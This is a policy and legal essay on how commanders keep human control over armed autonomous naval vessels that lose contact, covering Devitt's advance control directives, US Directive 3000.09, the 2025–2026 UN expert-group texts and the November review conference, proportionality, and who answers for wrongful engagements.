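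These rules should never loosen because the vessel loses contact, or a broken antenna would give it wider permission. When contact returns, they should loosen only after a human review. One drawback is that friendly ships won't know how long the vessel has been out of contact, so they still have to plan for the loosest rules.

Forgery is the easiest of the three threats to guard against. The sender can attach a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the vessel can reject any message whose code is wrong. An enemy could still record a genuine renewal and transmit it again later, so each message also needs a serial number or timestamp. Capture is harder to guard against, because a captured vessel may contain its key. Giving each vessel its own key would at least limit the damage to that vessel.

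A forged stop order wastes a patrol, but a forged order extending a weapon's permission to attack could lead it to sink a ferry. A navy could therefore let several headquarters send stop orders but allow only one or two to extend or widen a permission. That would make it easier to stop an attack in an emergency, though it would also give an enemy more authentication keys to steal.

### When the control ship is lost

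In November 2026, a month after the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* deployed with an uncrewed vessel, Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asked what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost. The Navy has not published an answer.

A vessel cannot distinguish a sunk control ship from a jammed one, because it receives no signal in either case. Suppose a control ship renews the authority of six vessels for 24 hours and sinks two hours later. All six may go on attacking for another 22 hours, and the only people who knew their exact limits may be dead. If the authority never expires, the vessels will stay armed until another commander reaches them.

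Losing the control ship also raises a legal difficulty. Devitt, drawing on work by legal scholars, writes that a military unit, whether human or machine, must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. Crewed ships have a line of succession for this, and a navy could name a successor for each uncrewed vessel before it leaves. The successor would need the keys, the contact schedule, the current limits and the number of attacks the vessel has already made. If the attack count was lost with the control ship, a new commander who allowed "two attacks" might be adding two to a cap that the vessel had already used up.

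Having a replacement control ship nearby is important because the distances can be long. Shephard quotes Admiral Caudle on having to cross 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific, which would take a ship more than ten days at 20 knots. A headquarters ashore could take over at once by satellite, but only if the link still worked.

The original ship may also have lost only its radio. If it regains contact after its successor has taken over, the autonomous vessel could receive two valid sets of orders. A simple rule would be for the vessel to obey the tighter limit wherever the orders conflict, until a higher headquarters decides who is in command. The vessel might miss a target in the meantime, but neither commander could loosen its limits by mistake.

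### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes a more thorough way to set limits, an "advance control directive". It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want or refuse in case they later can't decide for themselves. A commander would record what an autonomous system may do when nobody can intervene. Devitt claims this could preserve the commander's moral and legal responsibility for what the system does later.

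Besides the four engagement limits, the suggested directive would describe the system and its vulnerabilities, the conditions it needs, the permitted missions and the legal obligations. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and the records the system must keep. It should cover inaction too. In one of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel comes near a stranded ship but could help only by revealing its position.

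The commander would prepare the directive with legal advisers, engineers, and experts in simulation, decision-making and operations. For slow missions, Devitt suggests speeding up the simulation to keep people attentive. At 60 times normal speed, a three-day patrol takes 72 minutes, so a team could watch several in a day and change the limits after each. The team might well spot a badly drawn boundary or a ferry the planners had forgotten, but it would not spot a missing notice to a friendly submarine unless someone had thought to include that in the simulation.

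Devitt also holds that commanders can't be morally responsible if their staff give them only part of the relevant information. On that view, an officer who signs a summary that omits a late change has not really authorized the attack.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison is also a warning. Care directives have had some successes, but a large body of evidence shows that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations cover enough of what might happen. Devitt replies that autonomous systems can be limited to functions that people are able to plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. The first point is reasonable for a mission such as laying a sensor in an empty sea. The second misses the main problem, that circumstances may no longer match the directive. A relative or doctor can at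 least notice the mismatch, but a vessel may obey its directive perfectly without detecting it.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase differently. Their model is mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. A machine would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent. They argue that this suits war better than close human control because it doesn't depend on a continuous link that an enemy can cut.

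There is a good military argument for this flexibility. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand what their commander wants. Of its principles, Hepworth and colleagues class mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and understanding, intent, orders and initiative as only partly applicable. A directive for stopping an invasion might list the ships a vessel may attack and omit a ferry full of tanks. A vessel acting on its commander's intent might correctly add that ferry to its targets, or wrongly add one full of refugees.

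Both proposals remain largely untested. Devitt presents a method for developing directives and leaves the specific legal requirements and operational limits to each state. The chapter also describes a wargaming tool that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages, but it needs more development before anyone can validate it. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their approach with an imagined operation. A useful trial would give several teams the same patrol to plan, with some writing ordinary orders and others a directive. It would then test both in simulations with late submarines, missing notices and a sunken control ship, and compare the number of wrong engagements to see whether the extra preparation had helped.

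## Whether limits set in advance amount to human control

A commander who writes a sound directive, loads it correctly and warns every friendly submarine may still not know which ship the autonomous vessel will sink. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether setting limits in advance, without knowing the specific target, counts as human control. US policy and the UN drafts both call for limits on autonomous weapons, but neither gives a figure for how tight those limits must be.

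### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The policy requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack.

Under the rules on testing, testers must show that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version of the rules mentioned only time. Another rule, which dates from that version, says that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets because it has lost contact. An autonomous weapon may choose its own targets, but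 most new types need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service.

A vessel cut off from communications cannot get operator input, so it would have to end the engagement. This rule is useful, but it only holds the weapon to the commander's intentions. If the commander intends a ten-day patrol across a shipping route, a vessel that attacks ships there throughout the ten days complies with the clause. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

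The directive's wording may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on September 3. In July, a Just Security article described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse categories such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

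### The UN text of December 2025

The UN expert group recommended in 2023 that states limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The group's rolling text of December 2025 added a limit on the number of engagements and is the only one of these texts to name all four.

| Text | Time | Area | Types of target | Number of attacks |
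|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | Yes | No | No | No |
| US directive, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Not named, but "other constraints" could cover them | Not named, but "other constraints" could cover it |
| UN expert group's report, 2023 | Yes | Yes, as the scope of operations | Yes | Not named |
| UN rolling text, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the December text of the GGE on LAWS, as the expert group is known, states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by" limiting the four things in the table. A state could therefore set all four limits and still fall short of this aim if they were too loose for anyone to anticipate what the weapon would do.

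The limits are also recommendations, worded with "should". Elsewhere, the text prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It also recommends preventing a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention and giving it some means of deactivation.

In 2025 the group's chair asked states what they meant by "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). An armed vessel that has lost contact can be under human control only in this indirect way.

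### What the expert group adopted

The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) said that all 128 states in the convention had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use.

Paragraph 25 covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated before the adoption that the group understood the exceptions to distinguish weapons sent against a particular formation that personnel have themselves identified from weapons given a category of target. If a person sets only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. A vessel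 ordered to attack "enemy landing ships" within a set area, however small, therefore falls under paragraph 25.

During the final week, one delegation argued that the essential question was who determines the target, and that the precise moment of engagement mattered less (United Nations transcript). The chair's reading is similar. It distinguishes choosing a target from setting limits, but leaves open whether the limits are enough for human control.

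Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) criticizes the adopted definition of these systems. Earlier drafts covered only components with a functional link to the weapon. The adopted wording might also cover a loose network in which one sensor finds the target, a second confirms it and a third system fires, with the roles changing from hour to hour. If an uncrewed vessel took its targets from several drones, planners would have to make sure the limits applied to the whole network.

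The public statements only partly show which limits survived. Paragraph 36 of the July draft set out specific measures for human judgement and control, and the ICRC urged states to keep their level of detail. Türkiye's statement shortly before the adoption implies that paragraph 36(d) still restricted changes to mission parameters. The chair presented the report the following week at the preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the report specified how people exercise control and included "relevant measures", but did not list them. None of these statements confirms that any of the four engagement limits survived. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that "important paragraphs" had gone.

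The wording on control also seems to have shifted. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but Türkiye and the chair both spoke of "control and human judgment", which leaves open who or what exercises control. The difference may be minor, but the looser wording would help a government that wanted to count a software boundary as control.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

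### The November review conference

JURIST, a legal news service, reports that the convention's review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because decisions need consensus and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after they finish drafting it.

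The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

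A commander planning a patrol in late 2026 has no new treaty to follow. Türkiye said in September that the adopted elements created no new obligations, and that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. The existing law of war still applies, and governments interpret it in at least three ways.

### Control through planning

On one view, people control a weapon by deciding where, when and against what to send it. The Netherlands set out a fuller version of this view in the 2010s, when it placed control in a "wider loop" that included planning, choosing the weapon and assessing the likely damage before launch. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its forms and methods. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the United States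 rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, to which many delegations objected.

The best argument that limits set in advance amount to human control is that the person who fires a weapon often knows less than the people who planned the attack. A Harpoon crew can't see a ship beyond the horizon, and a pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that somebody else checked. If an intelligence cell has spent a day establishing that an area contains only enemy warships, an operator's final approval based on a blurred image adds little.

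A human deciding at the moment of attack can also make a grave mistake. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing 290 people. The crew had radar and radio, and the captain had authority to hold fire, but they mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce such harm. They might, but that depends on their error rates, which no navy has published for armed uncrewed vessels.

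Planning can't be a sufficient test of control, because every military operation involves some. Someone planned the *Seawolf*'s safety zone, too. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), an international lawyer and a philosopher of science, call the Dutch approach "deeply problematic" insofar as it leaves a weapon unrestrained after deployment, especially among civilians. A defender could answer that the engagement limits are the restraint. That answer would then depend on how tight the limits are, and the planning view has no standard for tightness beyond good faith and existing law.

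### Limits tight enough to foresee the effects

The ICRC accepts that people can exercise some control in advance, provided that the user can foresee and limit the effects. In August it asked states to keep the draft's prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, and a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (ICRC). Article 36 takes a similar view and has asked for specific rules on controlling the context in which a weapon operates.

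A person has to foresee an attack to judge how many civilians it may kill. Limits on area and time matter because they leave few enough possible events for a person to think through.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the peace institute SIPRI and the ICRC, describes three ways to keep control. A user can restrict the weapon itself, for example by target type and duration, control the surroundings by keeping civilians out, or supervise the weapon and intervene. A military can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. Operators who lose contact with a vessel can no longer supervise it, and the *Jagvivek* accident showed how little control even a peacetime navy has over who enters a stretch of ocean. Control then depends almost entirely on restricting the weapon, so a vessel out of contact needs much tighter limits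 than one with a working video link.

It is hard to decide how much foresight is enough. A commander always foresees something, and no text specifies whether a 1% or a 10% chance of hitting a merchant ship is acceptable. States that make the weapons would also judge their own foresight using data that outsiders can't see. Even so, under this account the commander at least has to provide facts that others can check later, such as the traffic density and the error rate in tests.

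### A human judgement on each attack

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of scholars, has proposed a stricter standard. Under it, a commander should have full awareness of the target area at the time of a specific attack, take an active part in the decision with enough time to think, and be able to stop the attack quickly. Austria has taken a similar position, stating that humans "must always remain in control", though its statement doesn't specify that a human must approve each shot.

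One reason for this standard is moral. Someone who approves attacks on "enemy frigates" has chosen a type of ship, but nobody has decided to kill the 150 people aboard a particular one. Supporters think a person should make that decision and be able to explain it. The practical reason is that a person can respond to events the limits don't cover. Someone watching a video feed might notice that a frigate's crew are taking to the boats, or might have heard that morning about a ceasefire.

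Approval can become a formality. An operator who has accepted 40 correct matches in a row may accept the next without checking it. The December text recommends that states reduce this tendency, called automation bias, as far as possible. Several older weapons would also fail the standard, including the CAPTOR mine, which releases its torpedo without anyone approving the individual attack.

The main drawback at sea of letting uncrewed vessels attack only while linked to a human operator is that an enemy could disarm them all by jamming. Supporters can accept this because an armed vessel could still watch, carry supplies, or attack whenever it had a link, but a navy facing an invasion probably wouldn't. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead want human control to vary with the weapon and its use, and think milder forms may be enough for certain defensive systems and for weapons in "very limited operational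 environments".

### An hour in empty water and ten days across a shipping route

Suppose a patrol aircraft finds no ships in a box 20 nautical miles on a side or within 25 nautical miles of its edges. A navy then launches a loitering munition that takes half an hour to arrive and searches the box for enemy warships for one hour. A 15-knot freighter can travel 22.5 nautical miles in that hour and a half, so one that starts outside the surveyed water can't reach the box before the search ends.

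A 35-knot ferry or a neutral frigate could still enter the area, and the aircraft may have missed a small wooden fishing boat. If it did, and the munition mistakes 1% of the bystanders it meets for warships, the chance of hitting the boat is about 1%. The commander can reduce the risks to the ferry and the frigate by surveying a wider belt and asking which neutral navies are nearby.

An uncrewed vessel might instead patrol a shipping route for ten days at 10 knots, with the same sensors, error rate and traffic density as in the three-day example. It would meet about 240 bystanders and attack 2.4 of them on average. The chance of at least one wrong engagement is 91%. A cap of one attack reduces that to 29%, which is still very high. In ten days a freighter at 15 knots can cover 3,600 nautical miles, so a ship that the vessel sinks near the end of the patrol may have been in another ocean when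 the commander approved it.

On the planning view, the one-hour search is clearly under human control. The ten-day patrol might be too, since a commander set its limits. Competent planners who worked out the 91% figure would presumably refuse to send the patrol, but a commander who never asked for the figure could have sent it in good faith. "Good faith human judgement and care" would therefore need to include a duty to find out the figure.

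The ICRC's approach separates the two missions most clearly. It would probably permit the one-hour search, subject to the problem of neutral warships, and reject the ten-day patrol. The patrol's commander can predict very well that something will go wrong, but not which ship it will involve, on which day, or how many people will be aboard. The patrol's effects aren't limited either, and the December prohibition requires users to be able to limit effects as well as anticipate them.

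Under ICRAC's standard, both missions fail if the link is down, because nobody could stop an attack. That seems too strict for the munition, which operates alone for 90 minutes in water that someone has just checked. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably count that water as one of their very limited environments. ICRAC's standard is right to rule out the ten-day patrol, but a foreseeability standard also does so without ruling out the safer mission.

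Requiring a new permission each day of the ten-day patrol would not give humans enough control, because a freighter can travel 360 nautical miles in a day. A better plan would let the vessel observe for all ten days but attack only within about an hour of a human survey of the box. The vessel would need to receive one short message each time and would lose most of its chances to attack.

### Proportionality when nobody knows the victims

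The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It concerns incidental harm from attacking a lawful target. If an autonomous vessel sinks a freighter by mistake, the question is instead whether anyone verified the target properly, and a commander can't excuse the mistake by pointing to warships the vessel also sank.

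Suppose the vessel finds an enemy corvette with a ferry carrying 400 people half a nautical mile away. If there is a 5% chance that the missile will hit the ferry and kill a quarter of those aboard, the attack is expected to kill five civilians. An officer on the spot would weigh this risk against the value of sinking this corvette today. A commander who planned the patrol a week earlier didn't know there would be a corvette or a ferry.

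The commander could replace the judgement with a fixed rule, such as holding fire whenever any other vessel is within 3 nautical miles of the target. A circle of that radius covers about 28 square nautical miles. With one merchant ship per 100 square nautical miles, the rule would block about a quarter of attacks on warships, and in a lane with five times the traffic it would block about three quarters. The rule would protect most bystanders that the radar can detect, but an enemy captain could use it to avoid attack by staying close to merchant ships.

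A fixed rule can account for civilian harm much better than for military advantage. The same corvette may be escorting a landing force on the first day and returning to port, damaged and unarmed, on the tenth. The commander can allow for this by assuming the lowest plausible advantage, which in practice means forbidding any attack likely to hurt civilians. A commander can therefore assess proportionality in advance for the one-hour search, but can do so for the ten-day patrol only with rules so cautious that they leave little civilian harm to weigh against military advantage.

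### Precautions after the link is gone

The San Remo Manual requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to take all feasible measures to find out whether protected ships are in the area. They must also choose methods and weapons that minimize harm, and an attack must stop as soon as it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

On one reading, the duty to stop an attack has no effect when the commander receives no data, because nothing can become apparent to them and the law doesn't demand the impossible. The duty to minimize harm still applies to the commander's earlier choice of a weapon that nobody could recall. Sending the isolated vessel looks hard to justify if a crewed frigate or a missile with a working data link could have done the job at acceptable risk, but it may have been the only feasible method if the alternative was to let an invasion fleet land.

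An autonomous vessel could be programmed to take some precautions itself, such as checking twice a ship whose identity is in doubt, broadcasting a warning to it, or holding fire if a sensor fails. These precautions help with mistakes that someone anticipated. To guard against other mistakes, the commander can only keep the mission short and away from traffic.

### What counts as one attack

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". This definition leaves it unclear whether a patrol that strikes eight ships in ten days has made eight attacks or one. The December text does little to clarify this, because it refers to a weapon's effects "in attack" in one place and to the number of its "engagements" in another.

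Whether a weapon's whole patrol counts as one attack or several can change whether a strike is lawful. If seven strikes sink valuable warships and harm no civilians, but the eighth sinks an old patrol boat and kills 40 ferry passengers, the eighth strike taken alone is probably disproportionate. If the patrol is one attack, a lawyer could weigh the 40 deaths against the military advantage of sinking all eight vessels. Britain and Germany, among others, declared when they joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that they would judge military advantage by the attack as a whole, not by isolated parts of it.

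Richard Moyes of Article 36 has argued against stretching the term "attack", because a single human judgement would then have to cover more and more violence. This is a good objection, and a broader definition also creates a problem for the military. If ten days of strikes are one attack, a commander who wants to count the military advantage of the whole patrol must also foresee the whole patrol's effects, which the commander can't do for a vessel crossing a shipping route.

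Two missiles fired at the same frigate within a minute are plainly one attack, and strikes on several ships in one convoy may be too. Strikes on unrelated ships three days apart have little in common except the vessel that made them. Treating those as separate attacks seems more faithful to Additional Protocol I, which forbids treating clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one for bombardment. But then the commander must have made an adequate judgement about each attack before the vessel left.

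### Who answers for an error inside valid limits

Suppose that on the eighth day the vessel sinks a ferry after misclassifying it as a landing ship. The ferry was inside the permitted area, the permission was in force, and this was the vessel's first attack. The software and sensors worked as designed.

The December text would keep states and individuals responsible at all times, since responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It would also require states to investigate such incidents and to operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command. It doesn't specify which individual would be responsible in the ferry case.

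A criminal case against the commander would be difficult. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough, but an honest mistake is not a crime. The case would therefore depend on what the commander knew. A prosecutor would have a plausible case for recklessness if staff had reported a 91% chance of a wrong engagement and the commander sent the vessel anyway, but almost no case if the reported chance had been 1%.

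This gives a commander a bad reason not to ask for the estimate. Military discipline can partly counter that, because negligence covers what a person should have known. Loughlin's court-martial convicted him over the *Awa Maru* although he did not know which ship he was firing at. A similar charge could apply to a commander who ignored a traffic survey, or to a tester who reported an error rate per image as if it were per ship. Investigators would need records of who knew what, which is a good reason to keep the decision records that Australia requires.

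But perhaps nobody was negligent. The testers may have used a reasonable range of ships, and the ferry may have been an unusual design. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. The usual reply is that the commander chose to release the weapon knowing it could make mistakes, as any weapon can. This reply is more convincing for the one-hour search, where the commander accepted a small and fairly well-understood risk, than for a patrol whose victims nobody could have predicted.

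The state may be liable even if no individual is guilty, because it is responsible for what its armed forces do. But it must have broken an obligation, and a government could argue that an unavoidable mistake after all feasible precautions breaks none. Governments sometimes pay without settling whether they were liable. Iraq paid about $27 million to the families of the sailors killed on the USS *Stark*, and the United States, without admitting liability, paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

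Payment after the fact depends on diplomacy and on knowing whose weapon it was. A state could instead promise in advance to compensate the victims of every wrong engagement by its autonomous weapons, whoever was at fault. The December text contains no such duty.
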